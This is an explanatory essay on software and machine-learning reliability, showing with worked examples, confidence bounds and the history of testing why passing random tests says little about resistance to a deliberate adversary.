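# Why random-sample testing says little about reliability against adversaries

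## Failure rates, failure sets and adversaries

Random-sample testing runs a system on randomly chosen inputs and counts how often it fails. Software engineers use it to estimate reliability, and machine-learning researchers use it whenever they report a model's accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples kept out of training. In both cases, the count estimates how often the system will fail on inputs of that kind. Many systems also face people who want them to fail and who choose inputs deliberately. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguished a reliable program, which must work despite random errors and mistakes, from a secure one, which must work while an intelligent opponent tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time.

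### One bad value among 2⁶⁴

Suppose a program takes a single 64-bit number as input, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. It handles all but one of them correctly, because a line in its code compares the input with a particular constant and does the wrong thing when they match.

A tester who draws numbers uniformly at random hits that constant with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ per draw, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. An event of probability p takes 1/p independent draws on average, so the tester needs 2⁶⁴ draws. At a billion draws a second, that takes about 585 years. Never repeating a number would cut the average to 292 years. Someone who reads the source file can type in the constant and make the program fail every time.

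*Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* gives the example of a branch that runs only if a 32-bit input equals 10. A random input has one chance in 2³² of entering the branch, so random tests may never run the code behind it and would then miss any security bug there. At a billion tests a second, 2³² draws would take about four seconds, but few real tests run anywhere near that fast, and each extra bit doubles the time needed.

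FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, contained a flaw of much the same shape for 16 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how it worked. A video frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg counted the slices with a 32-bit counter but stored each slice's number in a 16-bit table, where the value 65,535 meant "no slice here yet". In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice has exactly that number, so the decoder mistakes an empty position for a real neighbor, writes outside its memory and crashes. Real video has a handful of slices per frame. Researchers had fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated files over the years, and according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had hit the faulty line five million times. Reaching the line was never the difficulty. It misbehaves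 on one slice number, and the tests reached it with others. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic had set to read the code and look for vulnerabilities, found the flaw. (It was not a grave one: Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.)

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from software reliability. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) sets it out for suppliers of the European Space Agency. The *input space* is the set of all inputs the software might receive. An "input" includes everything that affects the outcome, even the computer's internal state, so the same input always produces the same output. Assuming that someone can tell whether the system's behavior is acceptable, the *failure set*, F, is the set of all inputs that lead to unacceptable behavior.

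The *test distribution*, D, is the list of probabilities with which testers draw the inputs. When they choose those probabilities to match real use, reliability engineers call D an *operational profile*. The *failure rate* is the probability that an input from D lies in the failure set:

p = D(F) = the sum of D(x) over every x in F.

A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and the distribution of its inputs, though people do confuse it with a count of the inputs that fail. Excel 2007 displayed 100,000 where certain calculations should have shown 65,535 or 65,536. BetaNews' *Microsoft Acknowledges Floating Point Bug in Excel 2007* recounts that the Microsoft developer David Gainer asked how likely anyone was to meet the problem, given that only 12 of the 9.214 × 10¹⁸ numbers Excel could store would trigger it. That is a share of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. But typing =850*77.1 into a cell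 was enough, and somebody had already run into the bug. Even without an adversary, those 12 numbers are far more likely to come up when people multiply prices by quantities than in a uniform draw from all storable numbers.

An *adversary* is an agent that chooses inputs in order to cause a failure. In *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues (2004) say that any defense must start with a realistic threat model, including an assessment of the adversary's capabilities. Here, a description of the adversary has to cover what it knows, which inputs it may submit (the set A), and its *search budget*, which is the number of attempts it can make or the money or computing time it can spend.

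A bank fraud shows how much the set A matters. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machines checked the PIN against the strip. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number, so a man with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, entered his own PIN, and took the other person's money. Customers who don't alter their strips never produce such a card, so years of honest use could have passed without revealing the fault. The thief could exploit it with knowledge of the strip, a card-encoding machine and hardly any search.

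Deciding what belongs in A is therefore part of the analysis, and it is easy to make the set too small. Strigini and Littlewood leave it to testers whether to try "illegal" inputs, such as asking an arcsine function for the arcsine of 2. Skipping such inputs is a reasonable way to save effort when the users are honest, but an adversary may send them if the interface accepts them. Anderson and Needham, by contrast, assume an opponent who controls the whole network and can change messages at will. They grant that this may seem extreme, but cite satellite television, where hackers replaced a chip in the decoder or put a PC between the decoder and the smartcard. Researchers who study image classifiers commonly use a much smaller A, containing only slight alterations of a genuine picture, and still find errors there.

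### The two claims

With these terms it is possible to write down what a tester usually establishes next to what a defender usually wants.

| | About frequency | About an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| In words | The probability of the failure set is small | No input the adversary can submit lies in the failure set |
| In symbols | D(F) ≤ ε | A ∩ F = ∅ |
| Depends on | The failure set and the test distribution | The failure set and the adversary's permitted inputs |
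| The 64-bit program | True, with ε = 2⁻⁶⁴ | False, if the adversary may submit any 64-bit number |

The last row proves that the left-hand claim does not imply the right-hand one. A stricter threshold would not help. For any positive ε there is some length n with 2⁻ⁿ below it, and a program that takes n-bit numbers and fails on exactly one of them passes the threshold but still fails whenever an adversary submits that number. Even a failure rate of zero is not enough if the adversary can submit inputs that never occur under D, as the man with the card encoder could.

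A low failure rate does guarantee reliability against an adversary in one simple case. If every input the adversary can submit has probability at least δ under the test distribution, and the failure rate is below δ, then none of those inputs can be a failure, because a single one would raise the rate to at least δ. This argument is useful for a system with a dozen possible inputs. For the 64-bit program under uniform draws, δ is 2⁻⁶⁴, and the only failure rate below that is zero. To establish that rate, the tester would have to check every value, which sampling was supposed to avoid.

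(The implication fails in the other direction as well. A program could go wrong on half of its inputs and be perfectly safe from an adversary whose requests all pass through a filter that blocks that half.)

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) expresses this contrast in terms of loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on an input. The *expected risk* is the average loss over the data distribution. The *worst-case risk* is the supremum, roughly the largest loss on any input that the distribution can produce. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected risk is the failure rate, and the worst-case risk is 1 if the model fails on any of those inputs. The 64-bit program has an expected risk of 5 × 10⁻²⁰ and a worst-case risk of 1. Uesato and colleagues point out that a model with low expected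 risk may do arbitrarily badly on any given input. They add that a sample gives a good estimate of the average loss, but finding the maximum naively requires searching the whole input space, and the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Even the worst-case risk covers only inputs that the data distribution can produce, and a real opponent may use others.

### Small is not the same as hard to find

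An attacker could find the 64-bit program's bad value immediately because it was visible in the code. A modified program could instead store a cryptographic hash of that value, which is easy to compute from the value but practically impossible to reverse. The program would hash each input and fail if the result matched the stored hash. The failure set would still have one member and the failure rate would still be 2⁻⁶⁴, but reading the code would no longer reveal the bad value. If the programmer had chosen it at random, the attacker would have to guess like anyone else.

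Mayo and Armstrong (2011) illustrate this with a password checker in *Tradeoffs in Targeted Fuzzing of Cyber Systems by Defenders and Attackers*. From the attacker's side, accepting the right password is a "fault" that the designers put there on purpose for authorized users. It works every time for anyone who knows the password. If the password is chosen at random from a large space, an attacker's chance of finding it by brute force is low and easy to calculate. For a 64-bit value, N different guesses succeed with probability N/2⁶⁴. If the user picked something short and memorable, attackers who start with simple strings will soon find it. In both cases the failure set has one member, and a tester who draws strings uniformly gets the same failure rate.

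The size of a failure set, meaning its probability under D, does not determine whether an adversary can reach it. That depends on what the adversary can learn from the code, whether the failing inputs follow a pattern, and how many guesses the adversary can make. A million machines, each making a billion guesses a second, would find even the random 64-bit value in under three hours on average, although the program and its failure rate would be unchanged.

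Strictly speaking, the password checker fails the worst-case claim in the table, because the attacker can submit the right password and merely does not know it. The defender has only the weaker assurance that an adversary with a given budget will probably not find a failure. Mayo and Armstrong write that a complex program that nobody can test exhaustively must always count as vulnerable to a sufficiently capable attacker, who in principle needs only one fault. They add that this may be too pessimistic about real attackers, whose computing power is limited. The less pessimistic view is clearly right for passwords, because of the strength of the hash and the way the password was chosen. No number of random login attempts would have established either one.

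### Two problems that look similar

Rare failures take many tests to measure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, note that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε trials, so a carmaker that can tolerate one crash per 100 million miles has to drive at least 100 million miles to check. They treat this task, which they call risk estimation, separately from failure search, which aims to find an input that makes the system fail. More miles or a better estimator will solve the carmaker's problem by giving a more accurate value of p, but that value reveals little about reliability against an adversary.

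Drift can also look like the adversarial problem. Real use seldom matches the test distribution exactly, and it varies from place to place. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of operating systems, whose operational profiles differ so much between users that the same software seems reliable to one and unreliable to another. A failure rate measured under one profile can therefore badly mislead people who work under another. The remedy is to find out how the new users behave and measure again. This works because the way they use the software doesn't depend on where the bugs are.

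An adversary chooses inputs according to where the failures are. If developers test a system against last year's attacks and repair the failures they find, the adversary moves to those that remain. Anderson and Needham contrast programming Murphy's computer, which is subject to ordinary bad luck, with programming Satan's, which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Their evidence comes from several cryptographic protocols, in which computers exchange some two to five messages to establish each other's identity. Denning and Sacco published one in 1982. In 1994 Abadi noticed that the recipient of a message could strip off its outer layer, re-encrypt the rest for a third party, and pass himself off as the sender. Another protocol, which Needham had helped to design, was seventeen years old when Lowe found an attack on it. Honest participants do not take messages apart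 and forward the pieces, so a trial among them, however long, would not have revealed these flaws.

Suppose, finally, that the tester knows the exact failure rate, 2⁻⁶⁴, and has a guarantee that ordinary use will always match the test distribution. This rules out sampling error and distribution shift, but someone who has the source file can still cause the failure by typing in the constant that triggers it.

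Results on random draws from a test distribution are *average-case evidence*, and a statement about every input an adversary can submit is a *worst-case claim*. Average-case evidence supports a worst-case claim only with further assumptions about the system or the adversary. In the easy case above, the assumption was that every input had at least some minimum probability. In the password checker example, the assumptions were a secret and a limit on guesses, and they supported only a weaker conclusion. Such assumptions have to be established by means other than drawing more samples.

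## What a run of passed random tests shows

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and the system handles every one correctly. This is the best possible result of random testing, and it supports an upper limit on the failure rate p that falls as n grows.

### The 3/n bound

At a failure rate of p, one random test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke, set that probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

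(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good once n reaches 30 or so. After 3,000 passes with no failures, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Here, 95% confidence means only that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such test runs would have no failures. For 99% confidence, the tester replaces the 3 with 4.6. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing, which supports a failure probability below 10⁻³ at 99% confidence.

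ISO 21448, a current safety standard for road vehicles, uses the same rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the standard requires a car to drive a distance of −ln(α) divided by the target rate without a hazardous event. Here α is the accepted risk of passing a car that misses the target, and an α of 0.05 makes −ln(α) about 3.

The Bayesian version starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes about p before the tests. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes and no failures, the assessor's updated distribution, the *posterior*, has density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ and mean 1/(n + 2). The mean is the probability the assessor should assign to the next random test failing. After 1,000 passes it is 1/1,002, about a third of the 3/n bound, which is larger because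 it is an upper limit rather than an average.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the formula to development methods. If all n systems built with a method have been sufficiently reliable, the probability that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still one chance in twelve that the next system will fall short.

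The uniform prior implies an expected failure rate of one half before testing, which hardly anyone who ships software would assume. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives a posterior mean of 1/(2n + 2), roughly half the uniform prior's. A run with no failures gives no basis for choosing between the two priors.

### The 10⁻⁹ requirement

For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of tests, and t hours without failure support a rate below 3/t per hour. Littlewood and Strigini say the most frequently quoted requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, for civil transport airplanes. The official figure excludes software faults, but they argue that it should cover every kind of failure if it came from an analysis of risk. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.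 Showing that a system meets the requirement by the 3/n rule would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated the testing time for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails once every 10¹⁰ hours on average. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114,000 years with ten, about as many as anyone can afford to test. Even then, one failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

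They also considered running the tests faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the tests would take only 1.3 years. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and usually has little capacity to spare, so testers can hardly speed up its tests. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs doesn't help either, because finding the last few bugs takes an equally impractical amount of time.

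Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. They assumed a constant failure rate and gave every possible rate equal prior weight. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. An assessor with no other information must therefore observe a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

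Other information could help, but it would have to supply nearly all the confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, software has run for 10³ hours without failing, and the assessor wants a 50% chance that it will survive 10⁶ hours. To reach that figure, the assessor must have put the chance at 46% before the test started, so the test added only four percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such strong prior beliefs and did not find enough. A bridge builder can make a structure stronger than its expected load requires, but software has no comparable measure of stress, and a small change of input can produce a completely different output. A proof of correctness applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining all the evidence helps a little, but nowhere near enough to reach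 10⁻⁹.

In 2011 they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged that the basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but there was now doubt about the equipment that runs the tests and the *oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each result is correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in 10⁹, compared with one in 10⁷ at Sizewell B, an earlier-generation nuclear power station. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, though other writers often credited them with one. How much a tester can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

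The Sizewell B reactor is a good example of a reliability level that random sampling can establish. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software-based part of its protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence justified this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. Some time after the reactor was licensed, engineers ran a large number of statistically representative tests, which supported the one-in-1,000 claim with high confidence.

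### Bringing in prior evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified parts of its design or watched similar systems in service. But they can rarely turn this knowledge into a full probability distribution over p, and a distribution chosen for convenience may imply beliefs they don't hold. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below the engineers' target". It then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give after the tests.

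Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply it to fatal accidents. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the 3/n rule asks for 275 million fatality-free miles to show that self-driving cars do no worse. Suppose the developers aim to be 100 times safer than that, at a target rate ε, and the assessor has confidence θ that they have succeeded. For a clean run, the least favorable prior places probability θ exactly at ε, the worst of the rates that meet the target. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the bound that the assessor wants to claim, where a clean run is as easy as possible to explain away. After n clean miles, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is therefore at least

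θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles if θ is 90%, but takes 476 million miles if θ is 10%, considerably more than the 3/n rule requires. No number of miles can support a bound tighter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better than ε.

An assessor may also have reason to think the software has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that good development practice and proofs bear much more directly on the *probability of perfection* than on any particular failure rate. Setting ε to zero in the formula covers this case. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the software is fault-free, showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 750 million hours without a failure. That is a quarter of the original figure, but still about 85,000 years.

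A perfect system would also be reliable against an adversary, because it would have no failures to find. But on the conservative view, confidence that a system is perfect stays at 90% however many random tests it passes. The remaining 10% of doubt may concern a fault so rare that the system would almost certainly pass anyway, like the single bad value among 2⁶⁴. An assessor who argues from perfection to reliability against an adversary can therefore rely only on evidence gathered before the tests.

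Much of the recent work concerns machine learning. Most established ways of gaining assurance can't be used with it, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), so operational evidence becomes more important. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's next move or overrides it. In one of their scenarios, it makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. If the log records whether the mistake was a false alarm or a missed danger, the assessor needs roughly 10¹³ further correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence. The calculated number is about a thousand times smaller if the log records only that a mistake occurred, so the missing detail makes a method designed to be conservative much too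 optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, conclude more generally that a result is conservative only relative to the evidence, the statistical model and the claim in question.

For language models, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, under a given operational profile. It also uses a set of priors instead of a single one. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to systems in which several models answer the same question and vote. They tested three models on reading chemical hazard statements from saved European Chemicals Agency pages. Their results illustrate how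 much such a calculation depends on its premises.

### What the bound takes for granted

Every bound described so far, classical or Bayesian, rests on the same four premises:

1. The tests come from the profile of real use.
2. The tests are independent of one another, and each has the same probability of failing.
3. The oracle reliably recognizes a failure.
4. The system in use is the system that passed the tests.

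Testers often assume a usage profile without measuring it. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests would concern chemicals with a single hazard statement and 80% chemicals with more than one, and they say that no usage log supports these figures. Testers who know the profile can correct for having sampled from a different one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to sort the test cases into classes and re-weight the results by how often each class should occur in use.

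Independence is harder to check and can change the result a great deal. One of the three models, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 70 runs on chemicals with two or more hazard statements. If those were 70 independent tests, its failure rate there would be below 4.2% with 95% confidence. But the runs covered only seven chemicals, ten times each. Counting each chemical as one test leaves seven passes, and the limit rises to 35%. (With so few tests, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n.) When Tunctürk and colleagues redid their Bayesian analysis by chemical, the upper end of their range for this model over the whole declared profile rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

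Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think that software breaks the second premise so often that most such calculations are worthless. One of their examples is a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter wraps around to zero. It succeeds 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles February 29. If it had started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of February 28, 2020. The 3/n rule would have put its failure rate below one in 11,000 hours, and it would have failed the next day.

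These are fair objections to careless counting. A tester using the statistical approach can answer them by treating everything from one reset to the next as a single long input. Counted this way, 65,535 runs without a reset are one test, and so are four years of continuous operation. Most systems have therefore passed far fewer tests than you would count from their logs.

When an assessor doubts that tests are independent, clean results can even lower confidence in a system. A long clean run may mean that the system is reliable, or only that conditions stayed easy. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for the second possibility in their vehicle example, the guaranteed confidence rose at first as clean results accumulated, then fell toward zero. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, conclude that an assessor who begins with too little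 confidence shouldn't bother with operational testing, because favorable results will eventually lower that confidence.

The third premise is that the oracle recognizes every failure. If it misses half of all failures at random, a clean run of n tests supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 6/n. If it never recognizes a certain kind of failure, no number of passed tests can limit how often that kind occurs. Some results can be hard to judge even with complete records. For example, when a car's monitor triggers the brakes and nothing bad happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was necessary.

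As for the fourth premise, Daniels and Tudor insist that testers start again whenever the software changes, unless they can justify keeping the old results. Machine-learning systems change often, and Salako and Muhammad restrict their bounds to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment. They cite a 2024 method by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini for carrying evidence across a change when the assessor has some prior confidence that the software is fault-free.

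### Why the inference runs one way

All four premises can hold, at least roughly, when a system faces only honest users. An adversary violates the first by definition. Butler and Finelli observe that software is either correct or incorrect on each input, and that its failures look random because the environment supplies the inputs at random. When an adversary chooses the inputs, p is no longer the probability that the next one causes a failure.

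The second premise also fails, because an adversary who finds a failing input can send it again. In the chemical tests, another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, failed on 7 of 69 runs (about 10%) with chemicals that had two or more hazard statements. All seven failures came from one chemical, which the testers had submitted ten times. Someone who wanted a wrong answer and knew which chemical to name would get one on most attempts.

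The other two premises may or may not hold, depending on the attack. An adversary may prefer failures that look like successes, as when the thief with the altered bank card passed the machine's PIN check every time. An adversary with access to the system may change it, as the satellite television hackers did when they replaced a chip in the decoder. Daniels and Tudor also describe a malicious actor who hides a function in the software and chooses the conditions that trigger it. The program may then work normally for years, and statistics gathered in that time would not reveal the hidden function.

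A failure in random testing is evidence against both kinds of reliability. It raises the estimate of p, and it identifies a member of the failure set that anyone who can submit that input can use. An adversary who doesn't know what the testers found can draw inputs from the same distribution and will find a failure after 1/p attempts on average. Unless a filter blocks the input or the failure depends on an internal state that the adversary can't bring about, one failure refutes the claim that no opponent can make the system fail.

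A clean run can't establish that claim unless it happens to cover every input the adversary can submit. Suppose the 64-bit program from the previous section passes a billion random tests. The 3/n rule gives a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁹. With 2⁶⁴ equally likely values, about 55 billion could still fail, and an adversary needs only one. More testing reduces that number in proportion, but bringing it below one would take more than 3 × 2⁶⁴ random draws, over three times as many tests as checking every value once.

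The bound does limit an attacker who can do no better than draw inputs at random from the test distribution, though few real attackers are restricted to this. If a system has passed all n of its tests, N such attempts have at most about a 3N/n chance of causing at least one failure. With a million passed tests, a thousand attempts would have at most about a 0.3% chance.

### The case for operational testing

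These limits are no reason to stop random testing. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing software. In *operational testing*, testers draw inputs from the profile of use and wait for failures. In *debug testing*, they look for faults, for example by trying extreme values or making sure that every part of the code runs. Most programmers firmly believe in debug testing. When a development method called Cleanroom almost entirely replaced it with operational testing, one critic wrote that Cleanroom led to "false confidence".

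Frankl and colleagues judge each testing method by the program's failure rate after the testers have fixed the bugs they found. By this measure, finding more bugs doesn't necessarily make a program better, because a debug tester may spend weeks on failures that would almost never occur in use. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first, so users will notice the repairs. It also provides an estimate of the resulting reliability.

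Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, adapted the comparison to self-driving cars, which companies can test by driving ordinary miles or staging dangerous situations. In their simplest model, the car has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a random situation and is completely repaired after the first failure. After t random tests, the fault remains with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)ᵗ. If each staged test reveals the fault with probability d, the expected rate after t staged tests is q(1 − d)ᵗ, so staged testing is better exactly when d is greater than q.

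For a fault with q = 1/10,000 and a budget of 10,000 tests, random testing reduces the expected failure rate to about 37% of its original value. Staged tests that are ten times more likely to hit the fault reduce it to less than 0.01% of that value. But if the engineers guess wrong about where the danger lies, and their tests are ten times less likely to hit the fault, 90% of the original rate remains. Which method is better depends on how good the engineers' guesses are.

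Staged tests, unlike random ones, may also not show how likely a crash is on an ordinary trip, even if a company works through every scenario on its list. To find out, the company has to measure the failure rate within each type of scenario and weight it by how often that type occurs on the road, which again requires the operational profile.

Operational testing measures the right quantity for accidental failure. Passengers, patients and power companies want to know how often a system will fail them, which is what p measures. This defense of operational testing depends on judging a bug's importance solely by how much it contributes to unreliability, as Frankl and colleagues explicitly do. By that standard, a bug that honest users would meet once in a thousand years is hardly worth fixing, even if an attacker could trigger it tomorrow.

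## How many rare bugs favor the attacker

Large programs can contain thousands of bugs that any one user is very unlikely to encounter. The best-known evidence comes from E. N. Adams of IBM, who analyzed the failure records of the company's mainframe operating systems in 1984. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in his data each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, put the share of these "5,000-year" bugs at more than 60%, perhaps because he included the next-rarest group. Either way, the systems had thousands of these bugs and still worked acceptably. Adams also found, as Fenton and Neil (1999) note in *Software metrics*, that a small proportion of the bugs caused most of the failures in use.

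The data set is tiny, as Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*, but it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had usage figures because it charged customers by machine usage. Most other records list bugs without hours of use, so nobody can calculate how rare each bug was.

Many rare bugs help an attacker because their rates add up. If a program has 5,000 bugs and each appears once in 5,000 years, the program fails about once a year. An attacker can use any of the bugs, so they would find one in about a year on average, even without reading the code or having any other special skill. The defender has to find the particular bug that the attacker found, which would take 5,000 years on average.

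### How slowly testing removes rare bugs

Fixing bugs during testing makes the attacker's job harder, but only slowly, as Brady, Anderson and Ball explain in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. Suppose that testers run random tests and, after every failure, fix the bug that caused it. If bug i affects a share Eᵢ of all tests, it remains after t tests with probability e^(−Eᵢt). In a program with a single bug, the chance that the next test fails therefore falls exponentially. But in Adams's records, which cover large systems with many bugs, that chance fell only as k/t, where k is a constant, so testers had to double the total amount of testing to double the average time between failures.

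Half of the explanation is simple counting. Let N(t) be the number of bugs left after t tests and E(t) the probability that the next test fails. Each failure removes one bug, so the expected number removed so far is the sum of the failure probabilities of all the tests so far. Those probabilities only go down as testers fix bugs, so every earlier test was at least as likely to fail as the next one:

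N(0) − N(t) = ∫₀ᵗ E(s) ds ≥ t·E(t)

E(t) ≤ [N(0) − N(t)] / t

The failure rate is thus at most the number of bugs removed divided by the number of tests. Brady and colleagues reach the same limit by an analogy with thermodynamics. The limit describes how reliable the program is after testers have fixed the failures they found, whereas the 3/n bound concerns what a tester may conclude from a run with no failures.

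After t tests, bug i contributes Eᵢe^(−Eᵢt) to the expected failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield show in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* that this contribution is largest when Eᵢ = 1/t. Testers have probably already removed a much more frequent bug, and a much rarer one hardly ever causes a failure. Each bug contributes at most 1/(et), where e ≈ 2.718, so a program that started with N bugs has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et).

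As testing goes on, the bugs that contribute most become rarer and rarer. If the program has bugs at every level of rarity, there are always some near the peak. Suppose that the number of bugs with rates between ε and ε + dε is (k/ε)dε, which puts about 2.3k bugs in every tenfold band of rates. Adding up their contributions gives

E(t) = ∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t.

Brady and colleagues argue that nearly every large system behaves this way over a wide range of t. This claim is less certain than the upper limit because it depends on how the bugs' rates vary. If all the bugs had the same rate, the failure rate would eventually fall exponentially. Adams's data do support a wide spread of rates. In Brady and colleagues' reading of his tables, the number of bugs in each band of rates rises as the bugs get rarer, then stays about the same among the rarest.

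Some systems improve even more slowly for a time. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total running time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. In a telephone switching system that Bishop and Bloomfield studied, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum that their formula predicts. It dropped when new sites installed the equipment, probably because they used it in ways that activated new faults.

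Brady and colleagues call one consequence of their model a version of Murphy's law: testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with the tests that the program has passed. For their proof, they write pᵢ for the probability that bug i survives and define

F = Σ pᵢ(log pᵢ + Eᵢt − 1)/t,

which resembles the free energy of a physical system. F is lowest when every pᵢ equals e^(−Eᵢt), and at that point it equals −N/t, so they take the lowest F to mean the largest N. This last step is loose, since F equals −N/t only at the minimum itself. The conclusion is easier to see without it. Testers who work this way fix a bug only after it has caused a failure, so every bug that no test has triggered is still there.

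The same mathematics describes natural selection, where the effect helps a species adapt with as few early deaths as possible and keep its genetic variety. In software, it leaves bugs that can surface when someone starts using the program differently. A bug in a rarely used part of a program is, on average, no safer than one elsewhere. Testers run that code less often, so the bugs they leave in it cause failures more often when it does run, which makes up for how seldom it runs.

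### An attacker with 1,000 hours a year

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson applied this to security. He imagined that Windows 2000 had a million bugs, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours. That number of bugs is plausible, since Littlewood later cited studies that found about 30 faults per thousand lines of commercial software. At that rate, the 35 million lines of Windows XP would contain just over a million faults.

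Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to stop him by finding the bugs first. He has the Windows source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied governments, which together are worth 10 million hours of testing a year.

If each of a million bugs causes one failure per billion hours, together they cause one per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one bug a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same time and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But under Anderson's assumptions, Brian's ten million hours of testing would find only about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so his chance is about 1%.

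| | Anderson's figures | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs Paddy finds in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Bugs Brian finds in a year | 100,000 | About 10,000 |
| Chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug after one year | 10% | 1% |
| The same chance after ten years | Treated as certain | 9.5% |

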